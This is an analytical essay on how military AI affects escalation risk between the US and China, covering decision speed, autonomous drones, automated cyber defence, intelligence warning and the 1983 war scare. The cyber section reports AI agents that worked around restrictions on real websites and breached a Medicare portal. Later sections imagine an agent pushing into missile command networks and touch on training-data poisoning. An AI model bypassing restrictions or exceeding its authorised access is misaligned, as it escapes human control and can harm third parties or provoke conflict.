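American officers mostly talk about using the time AI saves to act sooner. Cooper wanted leaders to make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Hvylya reported that Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command called shortening kill chains, the sequences from finding a target to hitting it, "universally good". Against Iran that made military sense. In a crisis with China, it would give Beijing less warning and therefore a reason to speed up its own forces. Commanders could instead keep the old deadline and use the extra minutes to check a second image or call the other side.

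A simple game illustrates why they might not. Each side can either require an officer's approval for every response or delegate some responses to software. If both require approval, each scores 3. If both delegate, the fighting may move too fast for them to control, and each scores 1. If only one delegates, it scores 2 because it wins the exchange but suffers from its software's mistakes. The slower side scores 0.

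Let *q* be the chance that the other side has delegated. Requiring approval then brings an average score of 3(1 − *q*), and delegating brings 2(1 − *q*) + *q*. Delegating is better when

*q* > 1/2

This is an assurance game, like the one over nuclear launch, but a side should delegate if it thinks there is a better than even chance that its rival has. If faster software raises the score for delegating alone to 2.5, a one-in-three chance is enough. Once that score passes 3, each side delegates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

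Neither government can inspect the other's software, so each has to guess from what the other fields and publishes. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an article on the Chinese military's news site, China Military Online, reports on Maven's part in the US military's shift to AI. Pentagon officials say one aim of their AI strategy is to deter China.

The NSCAI commissioners made a similar case for using AI everywhere. In a passage that HSToday quoted, they wrote that people could not keep up with drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks unaided. After a war game with AI-driven forces, RAND researchers also saw strong incentives for each side to use autonomous systems "early and extensively", according to Security Management's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*.

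The game exaggerates the problem by treating delegation as a single choice. A navy can let software shoot down incoming missiles while its officers decide whether to fire back. The commissioners' examples were all defensive, and faster defenses threaten a rival less than faster attacks do. The pressure is greatest where the same system both defends and attacks, or where a side can win by hitting launchers before they fire.

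### Chinese writing on speed

Chinese military authors also value speed. They call their goal "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI supports or carries out work from surveillance to command. A July 2026 article in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued that a more complex battlefield required intelligentized command and control. In August, InternetUA summarised an article in which Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to generate the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. A second article, by scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposed a smaller role for software, which would help commanders process information and develop plans.

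The PLA also wants to strike faster. SpaceNews describes the PLA's concept of "multi-domain precision warfare", which combines AI, big data and satellites to find an enemy's weak points and guide missiles to them. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* says that China has more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance, and that they help the PLA monitor American forces across the Pacific.

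China is also moving towards a nuclear posture that would give its leaders less time to decide, with or without AI. The Department of Defense believes that the PLA wants to be able to launch a counterstrike before the first warheads land. Leaders who plan to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards don't face that deadline. According to the department, China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

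Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find a strong emphasis on reaction speed in Chinese nuclear writing. They cite official praise for a research director in the PLA's missile force who eliminated security measures that slowed command and control. But they also cite Chinese analysts who believe AI in early-warning sensors could give leaders more time to decide, a hope some Americans share.

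Journal articles are proposals and may describe abilities the PLA lacks. The *PLA Daily* has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, although Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA will keep to this position. An American planner who reads only Zhu will probably estimate a higher *q* than one who also reads the *PLA Daily*.

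### Whether leaders can wait

The main objection to the argument about speed is that political leaders usually take days to decide in a crisis, however quickly the military can identify targets. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade six days after he learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Maven would not force a president to decide any faster.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, supports this view even for nuclear weapons. After interviewing 33 experts and running two tabletop exercises, the researchers concluded that a president can always choose to gather more information instead of using nuclear weapons. Of the extreme situations they considered, they thought the most likely was a regional war in which an adversary had already used a nuclear weapon. Pressure to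 respond would then build over hours or days, without a fixed deadline. The president might have just minutes in only a few cases, such as a large attack on American nuclear forces.

Chambers and colleagues also looked for ways to relieve the time pressure. AI could plausibly help with some of these, such as spotting an adversary's preparations earlier or presenting critical information to the president more clearly. Others, such as having advisers rehearse their roles and making nuclear forces harder to destroy, have little to do with software. Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep the option of a prompt nuclear response because they thought it helped deter attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of that option argue that the time pressure could start a nuclear war by accident.

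The objection is stronger for presidents than for the people under their command. A destroyer captain off Taiwan has minutes at most to deal with an approaching missile. While Washington deliberates for several days, commanders may make many such decisions, and any one of them could change the situation the president is considering. At the theatre level, US doctrine already accepts possible false warnings to gain time to alert forces, according to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

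Chambers and colleagues acknowledged that a president who waits may end up in a graver situation. In a conventional war, if Chinese missiles could destroy most of the bombers on Guam within the hour, a president who waited would risk losing them. Faster Chinese targeting would add to the pressure to strike first. Spreading the bombers over more airfields would reduce that pressure, and might give the president more time than any improvement in software.

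## How automated forces could escalate a clash by accident

People made every decision in the Taiwan case, even though they had little time. Suppose instead that both navies have sent out uncrewed boats with permission to respond to threats on their own. An American boat approaches a Chinese one to identify it. The Chinese boat's software classifies the approach as hostile and jams the American boat's radio link. The American boat's rules treat jamming as a sign of attack, so it points its targeting radar at the source. The Chinese boat detects the radar and fires. Neither boat has malfunctioned, and one is sinking before an officer on either side has looked at a screen. No authorised person intended the shot, which makes this accidental escalation, although much of the literature calls it inadvertent.

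### Two systems that have never met

Each navy has tested its boat only against its own guess about how the other's boat behaves. Suppose each boat answers with 1.2 times the force it meets, because its navy hopes that a slightly stronger answer will deter the next provocation. The simulated enemy in each navy's tests answers with only 0.7 times the force it meets. In the tests, each round of action and reply multiplies the intensity by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the exchange always dies out. When the two real boats meet, each round multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and after five rounds the exchange is about six times as intense as at the start. An exchange grows whenever the product of the two boats' multipliers is above 1, and each navy knows only its own boat's multiplier.

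Human crews can de-escalate such an exchange. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) gives the example of a broad order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which a captain can apply to a situation nobody foresaw, or even disregard if it no longer fits. Conventional autonomous systems follow rules that commanders must set in advance. Language models can now interpret broad orders too, but not always as the commander intended.

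Militaries want autonomy partly so that drones can keep operating when an enemy cuts their communications, but losing the link also prevents operators from recalling them. CNAS points out that fighting could therefore continue after leaders had agreed to stop. The rival government also has to guess whether a drone fired on orders or because of a fault. Neither problem is new. In 1815, for example, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because the news that their governments had signed a peace treaty had not yet reached them.

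Automated systems are more likely to make errors in unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. It also warns that tuning a weapon in temperate Europe may make it perform worse in East Asia, even if its training data covered both. These examples are hypothetical, but it is well documented that civilian AI performs much worse outside the conditions in which it was trained or tested.

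### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Finance offers a well-documented case of programs driving each other to extremes. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which added to the volume. If resale raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the fund's program would go from trying to sell 900 in the next minute to trying to sell 2,700, even though no more investors wanted to hold the contracts.

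FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 in all, while investors who wanted to hold the contracts had bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 as prices recovered. Together, the programs briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value, though none had been designed to crash the market.

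CNAS (2018) used stock trading as a warning about war at machine speed, but a war would be harder to halt. The exchange could halt E-Mini trading because every trader used its computers and had accepted its rules. In June 2010 regulators extended the principle, requiring all US markets to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Rival armies have no exchange above them and have agreed no automatic pause, which would in any case help whichever side was losing. Fighting also doesn't correct itself the way a falling share price does when it eventually attracts buyers, because a country that loses a ship has a reason to hit back.

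In another respect, the comparison with the flash crash makes war look more dangerous than it is. Trading programs can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. Boats take minutes to reach each other and carry few missiles, so a clash between a handful of them may end when the missiles run out. The flash crash is a better guide to conflict on computer networks, where attacks need no travel time and software can repeat them indefinitely.

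### Cyber defences that strike back

Defenders of computer networks have little choice but to automate. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, argues in an article on RAND's work that attackers' software will act at machine speed, so waiting for a person to approve each countermeasure would cause critical delays. The danger comes from software that goes beyond blocking an intruder and attacks the intruder's systems. Schmidt feared that governments would go further, to "automated preemption".

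Software that pre-empts attacks automatically would in effect follow the model's first-strike rule, under which a leader strikes when *p*, the chance that the other side will attack, exceeds *a*/*b*. Officials would have to program that threshold in peacetime, for a crisis they could not foresee. *p* is also especially hard to estimate in a computer network. An intruder who wants to steal files and one who wants to shut down a power grid may start in the same way, and both can route their traffic through computers in a third country. A Chinese defence program could therefore mistake American spying for the start of an attack and strike the computers of a Japanese hospital that the spies had routed their traffic through.

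A counterattack may also spread. NotPetya, the malware that Schmidt cited, entered Ukraine through an update to accounting software and copied itself to companies around the world, including some in Russia. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but AI agents can improvise, and several did so in 2026 although nobody had asked them to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

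Those were civilian systems and the direct effects were minor. The Medicare breach came from a company in an allied country, and Australia had no reason to suspect an act of war. If an AI agent belonging to the Chinese military breached an American logistics network during a crisis, Beijing could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it, but would have great difficulty proving it.

So far, though, governments have responded to cyberattacks slowly and mildly, and they sometimes use cyberattacks to avoid more violent responses. When Iran shot down an American naval drone in June 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike, a case that Lin-Greenberg (2022) discusses in *Wargame of Drones*. But people chose that response after weighing the alternatives, and software that retaliates automatically would remove that choice.

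### Small chances and many encounters

A system can be very reliable and still cause an incident if it meets rivals often enough. Let *p* now stand for the chance that one encounter between automated forces produces a dangerous incident, such as an unintended shot. The chance of getting through *n* encounters without any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this comes to about 63 per cent. A thousand encounters is plausible, given the 49 Chinese military aircraft around Taiwan on 2 November alone. The value of *p* is invented, and nobody outside the two militaries has the data to estimate it.

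The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, which they would not be, because hundreds of drones may run the same software and share the same fault. For the same average number of incidents, a shared fault raises both the chance of no incidents and the chance of several close together, perhaps on the first day of a crisis, when both sides change their settings. Engineers may correct a fault after the first incident, which would lower *p* for later encounters.

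Few incidents would lead to war. Suppose that one in four kills somebody, that the other government interprets one in five of those as a deliberate attack, that it answers half of these with force, and that the two sides then fail to stop fighting in one case out of five. Multiplying these figures gives one war for every 200 incidents. A thousand encounters would then have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one incident, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a war. Most of these figures would be higher in a confrontation over Taiwan, and doubling three of them raises the chance of war to about 4 per cent. Good software lowers only *p*, the chance that an encounter produces an incident. The other figures depend mainly on how people behave, and wargames can provide some evidence about that.

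### Wargames with drones and thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes the best-known wargame, set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, and China replied with a full missile attack on their fleets. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines had "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage", and that the first human deaths changed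 the course of the game.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the American and Japanese players chose to carry out the sinking that caused the first deaths. They had lost patience after attacks that China may have thought low-risk because nobody was aboard the targets. The game is therefore better evidence that people misread what machines do than that machines escalate a war beyond human control. It was also a single exploratory game, and the result could have been different with other players. It did suggest that it is safer for humans to make the decisions and machines to take the physical risks. The United States and Japan came closer to that arrangement than China did, but they lost the initiative.

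Lin-Greenberg designed his games as an experiment, dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a similar aircraft with four people on board in an otherwise identical scenario. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the others did. One team's view was "We are not going to war over a Predator." If losing a crew had made no difference, the chance of the three strike decisions falling on exactly those three teams would have been 1 in 35. In a survey of 158 American officers, respondents also wanted, on average, a milder response to a lost drone than to a lost crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

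Real cases fit the pattern. Russia did not visibly retaliate when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. This is the best evidence that automation could make a clash less dangerous, but it concerns the loss of a drone. In the Taiwan case, the drone hits a destroyer and kills sailors, so Washington would probably react more like the teams that lost a crew. The drones in Lin-Greenberg's games also had human pilots on the ground, and the games had no opponent who could respond.

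Drones may also make clashes more common. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that leaders use drones more readily because no crew is at risk, which leads to more frequent conflicts that are less likely to escalate. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn that between equal rivals, each low-intensity clash still carries some risk of a wider war. In the incident arithmetic, drones increase *n*, the number of incidents, and reduce the chance that each one leads to war. If they tripled the number of incidents and halved that chance, the overall risk would still rise by half.

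A newer experiment found little sign that AI itself alarms decision-makers. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 exercise in which 29 people with at least ten years in national security responded to a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. Only one of the two groups knew how far the rival had adopted AI. The groups' first responses did not differ to a statistically significant degree, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, instead of relying on force alone. Players who did not know the rival's AI abilities put more effort into contacting it. With only 29 players, though, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. It also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, not how much the machines could do without people, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if two automated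 forces met at sea.

CSIS made a fair complaint that nobody had properly tested the earlier literature's claims about "flash wars". Not enough has changed since. In September 2026, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* was still calling for games that researchers run many times under controlled conditions.

### Whether accidents start wars

Sceptics argue that leaders who do not want a war can usually find a way to keep an accident from starting one. Their best evidence is the number of deadly incidents that did not lead to war. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States mobilised forces but did not attack. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded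 letter.

Uncertainty about AI could reinforce that restraint. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues this for nuclear forces, because militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike tying their own hands. It also explains that such caution may come late, because users tend to expect too much of a new technology at first, and too little after accidents have disappointed them. Caution may therefore depend partly on accidents having already happened. It is also likely to be weaker for a cheap patrol boat than for a nuclear missile, because a mistake with the boat seems tolerable. And a navy that expects jamming has a strong reason to let its boats do more on their own, even if it doesn't trust them much.

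The lack of an accidental war between nuclear powers so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the yearly chance of such a war were 4 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 75 years without one. There have also been narrow escapes. In October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy came close to ordering strikes on the missile sites there.

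In most of these cases, leaders had days to deal with a single incident. Automated forces could sink a dozen ships before the first telephone call. CNAS expects that people would still decide how to respond in most cases. If they chose war, historians would probably record it as a deliberate decision, even though neither government would have faced that choice without the accident.

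## How AI changes intelligence gathering and warning

After an accident at sea, leaders decide how to respond based on what their intelligence officers report about who fired, whether anyone ordered it and what the other side is preparing. In *ai and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as leaders delegating observation and interpretation to people who can look where they cannot. Those people now delegate some of this work to software. In the first-strike model, the results affect *p*, a leader's estimate of the chance that the other side will attack.

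### AI in the intelligence cycle

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. They collect raw material, process it into a usable form, analyse what it means and deliver the result to leaders, whose next questions start another round.

In collection, software can redirect sensors as events develop. In the Taiwan case, if a satellite image showed an empty launcher shelter, software might automatically direct another satellite to search the nearby roads. Some sensors can also sort their own data and transmit only the most important part, which helps when an enemy is jamming the link.

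AI has probably saved the most labour in processing. At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Analysts can then concentrate on the few relevant messages among the millions intercepted. Maven does similar work on images.

The CIA has a platform called OSIRIS that uses language models to summarise public sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. Intelligence used to reach senior policymakers mainly through a daily written brief, but some AI-generated products now reach them with minimal human involvement.

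The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, wanted to go much further. In Chapter 5 of its report, *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, it told the agencies to automate every stage as far as possible and to run all their data through AI before a human analyst saw any of it. Reports would go out "at machine speed", in formats that other agencies' computers could read. The agencies would then join their streams of images, intercepts and public information into one continuous pipeline, run by software that kept learning. The commissioners expected the pipeline to make accurate prediction possible.

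Intelligence agencies turned to AI because the volume of data was growing faster than analysts could read it. But a slower system can help in a crisis, because it gives people time to notice, for example, that a report rests on a bad translation.

By 2026, American agencies had automated parts of this cycle but had not joined them into the planned pipeline. The Cipher Brief describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to check the sources and approve the product. The article treats most of this delay as a management problem, but some of it is spent on checks that catch mistakes. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, but said they were still working out how to validate and cite its output.

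The agencies' leaders want to move faster. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none existed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In September, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to be done "much faster" with AI.

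Outsiders know less about Chinese practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to translate English and Ukrainian, recognise the voices of important leaders, learn the normal pattern of ship traffic and write weekly and monthly reports. It also wanted forecasts of social unrest and political tension, drawn from news, social media and business data. Most requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. They do not show which systems the PLA put into service. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues) found that many PLA decision-makers have begun to recognise that integrating AI will be hard and might create weaknesses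 for rivals to exploit.

Probasco and colleagues warn that if Beijing comes to rely on software to interpret world events, Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals. An American president might call an aircraft carrier home to show restraint. A Chinese diplomat would probably understand the gesture, but a program that forecasts tension from news reports might give more weight to a week of angry editorials.

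### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system would mostly give false alarms. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days when no attack is being prepared. Suppose the other side has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preparing an attack on any given day. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system would give roughly one correct alarm and 100 false ones.

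Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with how likely something was beforehand, gives the exact figure. Let *r* be the daily chance of attack preparations, *c* the share of them that the system catches and *f* the share of quiet days with a false alarm. The chance that an alarm is right is

*cr* / (*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*)) = 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent.

Suppose a second, equally accurate system monitors radio traffic while the first examines images. If their errors are independent, only one in a thousand of the first system's false alarms will coincide with a false alarm from the second. When both systems give an alarm, the warning is then correct about 91 per cent of the time.

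That improvement disappears quickly if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. They might use the same language model, train on the same images or depend on the same intercepted message.

| Evidence | Chance that the preparations are real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| Two alarms, independent | 91% |
| Two alarms, where the second system repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
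| Two alarms, where the second system repeats 90% of them | 1.1% |

Repeating one false alarm in ten is enough to cut the figure from 91 to 9 per cent. The commission's pipeline could make shared errors more common, because every agency's software would take in every other agency's output. A president might then be told that three agencies agree when all three are relying on the same mistranslated sentence. Human analysts also copy each other's mistakes, but their agencies keep some separate sources and habits.

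The 1 in 100,000 figure is for quiet times. In a serious crisis over Taiwan, the chance that China was preparing to attack might be 1 in 100 on a given day, and a single alarm from the same system would be right 91 per cent of the time. But a crisis also produces more false alarms, because both sides disperse launchers and put crews on alert as a precaution. If the system gave a false alarm on 5 per cent of crisis days instead of 0.1 per cent, an alarm would be right only 17 per cent of the time.

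In the first-strike model, a leader whose threshold was 0.3 would strike if given the higher figure and wait if given the lower one. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate in peacetime, but they have hardly any data from crises between nuclear powers. They also cannot verify the 99 per cent figure, because they have almost no real preparations for such an attack to test the system on.

### The Soviet attempt to compute the danger of attack

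In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union tried to automate part of this judgment. The KGB, its main intelligence service, developed a computer model to warn when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The wider warning programme became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) describes the model in detail. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board produced this top-secret report, which the US government partly declassified in 2015.

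The KGB began using the model in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

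The score measured relative strength, so a stagnating Soviet economy could push it towards the danger line even if nothing had changed in Washington. Relative strength is not evidence that anyone is planning an attack, but KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The score may still have been a fair measure of Soviet weakness. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads their war plans required.

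The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, reportedly received the model's results monthly. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that a single number appealed to Politburo members because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But the board could not establish how much the model influenced them, and it found no evidence that they had based any military plans on it.

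KGB officers abroad had to search for more direct signs of attack. In 1981 the agency's chief, Yuri Andropov, made strategic warning its top priority. According to a 1997 CIA monograph, memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the effort. The KGB told its officers to monitor flows of money and gold on Wall Street and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles lists other proposed indicators, including full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives and officials who abruptly left dinners.

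In February 1983 the KGB ordered its stations in London and other NATO capitals to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the political officers working on the task in London believed an attack was imminent, but the station sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow. Two of the officers later suspected that the station was partly to blame for Moscow's fears. The advisory board described a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious.

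Software that directs its own sensors could create a similar cycle even if no one wanted to please a superior. Suppose each satellite pass over a missile base has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false sign of attack. Ten passes a day would produce at least one false sign on about 10 per cent of days, and 100 passes on about 63 per cent. If the software ordered more passes after each false sign, the base would look more threatening the longer the software monitored it. Designers can prevent this by making the software take into account the number of passes as well as the signs they produce.

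### How close the war scare came to war

The KGB said in its February 1983 orders that NATO consultations on nuclear weapons were probably part of the immediate preparations for an attack. That November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise to practise its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights and put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, include an American general's account that one Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The general, Leonard Perroots, then headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe and decided against raising the alert level of American forces in response.

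The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". Miles disagrees. He argues, using archives from several former Warsaw Pact countries, that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its 292 indicators were not final until 1986, and a month before the exercise the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said the fundamental decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf thought RYaN was a waste of time. Miles also points out that most accounts of a near-war trace back to a single source, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer and British agent.

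The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and Miles acknowledges that it did not always trust its allies. The KGB may have run the computer model in Moscow while telling East Berlin mainly about the unfinished list of indicators, which would reconcile some of his evidence with the American report. His case that war was not close is still strong, because Soviet leaders did not mention the exercise in their memoirs and he found no sign that they considered striking first. According to a reply to the sceptics on the History News Network, there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, but the tensions of the period did raise the risk of war through miscalculation.

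Distrust of computers may have made RYaN less dangerous. According to Miles, a senior party official pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and wanted any Soviet system to be treated with the same scepticism. Analysts who use AI every day may be less wary of it.

### Fake evidence and poisoned data

The commission admitted that rivals' use of AI could make American agencies easier to deceive. In one request that Probasco and colleagues examined, the PLA asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The system would replace faces in videos and generate whole scenes with sound. The PLA also wanted software to detect such fakes, with four separate detection models and three sets of test data. The use of several models suggests that PLA staff do not expect any single model to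 catch every fake.

Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a report on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, warns that AI-generated material could make open sources less useful for intelligence. If someone released a fake recording of a Chinese general ordering a missile launch and hundreds of websites copied it, software that reads public sources could count the copies as hundreds of separate reports. Fakes also make true evidence less convincing. During the Cuban missile crisis, American diplomats showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missiles. If a Chinese drone hit an American destroyer today and Beijing released genuine data proving that the drone had lost its radio link beforehand, Washington might suspect a forgery.

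Poisoned data interferes with what a system learns. An adversary might slip mislabelled pictures into a training set so that software mistakes missile launchers for fuel lorries. It could achieve much the same effect by changing its own behaviour instead of tampering with the data. If Chinese crews drove their launchers out every week for a year, software that kept learning might come to treat the movement as routine. In 1968 the Soviet Union used military exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

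This kind of deception helps an attacker achieve surprise. States have less reason to fake preparations for an attack they do not intend, since the other side might strike first, but they can accidentally make it seem that they are planning one. In the early 1980s, American agencies gave their double agents documents to pass to Soviet intelligence. According to an FBI comment in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's report, some of these documents could have suggested that the United States was able and willing to attack first. KGB officers were looking for such evidence at the time.

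### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

Looking harder for signs of attack can alarm the other side. In August 1983 the KGB told its stations to watch for increased NATO intelligence activity, and three months later, during Able Archer, the Soviet Union sharply increased its own intelligence activity. If both sides regard extra spying as a warning sign, one side's nervousness will tend to spread to the other. AI could make this worse by making it easier to search more places more often.

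The problem is most serious in military computer networks. Suppose American officials use an AI agent to find out whether Chinese missile launchers are about to fire. The agent breaks into a logistics computer and follows a connection into the network that carries the launchers' orders. The officials only want reassurance, but Chinese technicians who discovered the agent would have to consider that the United States was about to disable the missiles. They might advise firing while they still could. A human hacker might have recognised the network and stopped, but an AI agent might continue, as several agents worked around restrictions in 2026.

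The same agent program could also be running in dozens of networks at once. Defenders who found it in one would know what to look for and might find the rest within hours. Spying that had gone on for months would then look like a coordinated attack that had just begun.

Both countries already mix spying with preparations for sabotage. Probasco and colleagues say the Chinese hacking campaigns Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon suggest that Beijing is monitoring American telecommunications and may be preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. The CIA made offensive cyber operations a core mission of its cyber intelligence centre in a 2026 reorganisation, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). A Chinese defender who finds the CIA's software in a military network therefore has less reason to assume it is there only to spy. Still, neither Chinese campaign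 led to military action, and governments have long tolerated much of each other's spying. But most of that experience comes from peacetime, when defenders have weeks to study an intrusion.

### How better intelligence could prevent a war

A good warning system is useful even when it gives no alarm. In a crisis where the daily chance of Chinese attack preparations is 1 in 100, a system that catches 99 per cent of preparations and gives false alarms on 5 per cent of days would give no alarm on about 94 days out of 100. On those days the chance of preparations would be only about 1 in 10,000, and a president could reasonably wait. But if deception cut the detection rate to 50 per cent, the chance on a day without an alarm would be about 1 in 190.

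AI could also help analysts check an alarm. In the Taiwan case, software could search years of images in minutes to see whether the same missile unit leaves its base every November and whether fuel and command vehicles usually go with it. Perroots had no such help in 1983. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that officers in his position had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". A 1989 CIA memo published by the National Security Archive warned that without timely and accurate warning, another officer might have recommended a precautionary alert, which could have led to serious escalation.

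Some of the missing information was already in government files. The FBI had noticed that Soviet intelligence had been collecting more on American military plans since 1982, and that Czechoslovak intelligence was aggressively looking for signs of war. Neither observation reached the analysts assessing Soviet fears. The best argument for the commission's pipeline is that it is designed to connect such scattered reports. Agencies could use AI to bring the reports together and still have separate teams, using different software, judge what they mean.

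Intelligence can also expose a bluff. If a country moves launchers out of their base for show but keeps the warheads in storage, a rival that knows this can avoid overreacting. In 1984, however, American analysts thought the Soviet Union was bluffing and told the president that its talk of war was propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that they had explained away the facts that did not fit. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate its likelihood, and state how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. By that standard, even a 10 per cent chance that Soviet leaders were truly afraid would have justified more care with military exercises. A language model can draft several such explanations in minutes if someone asks it for alternatives.

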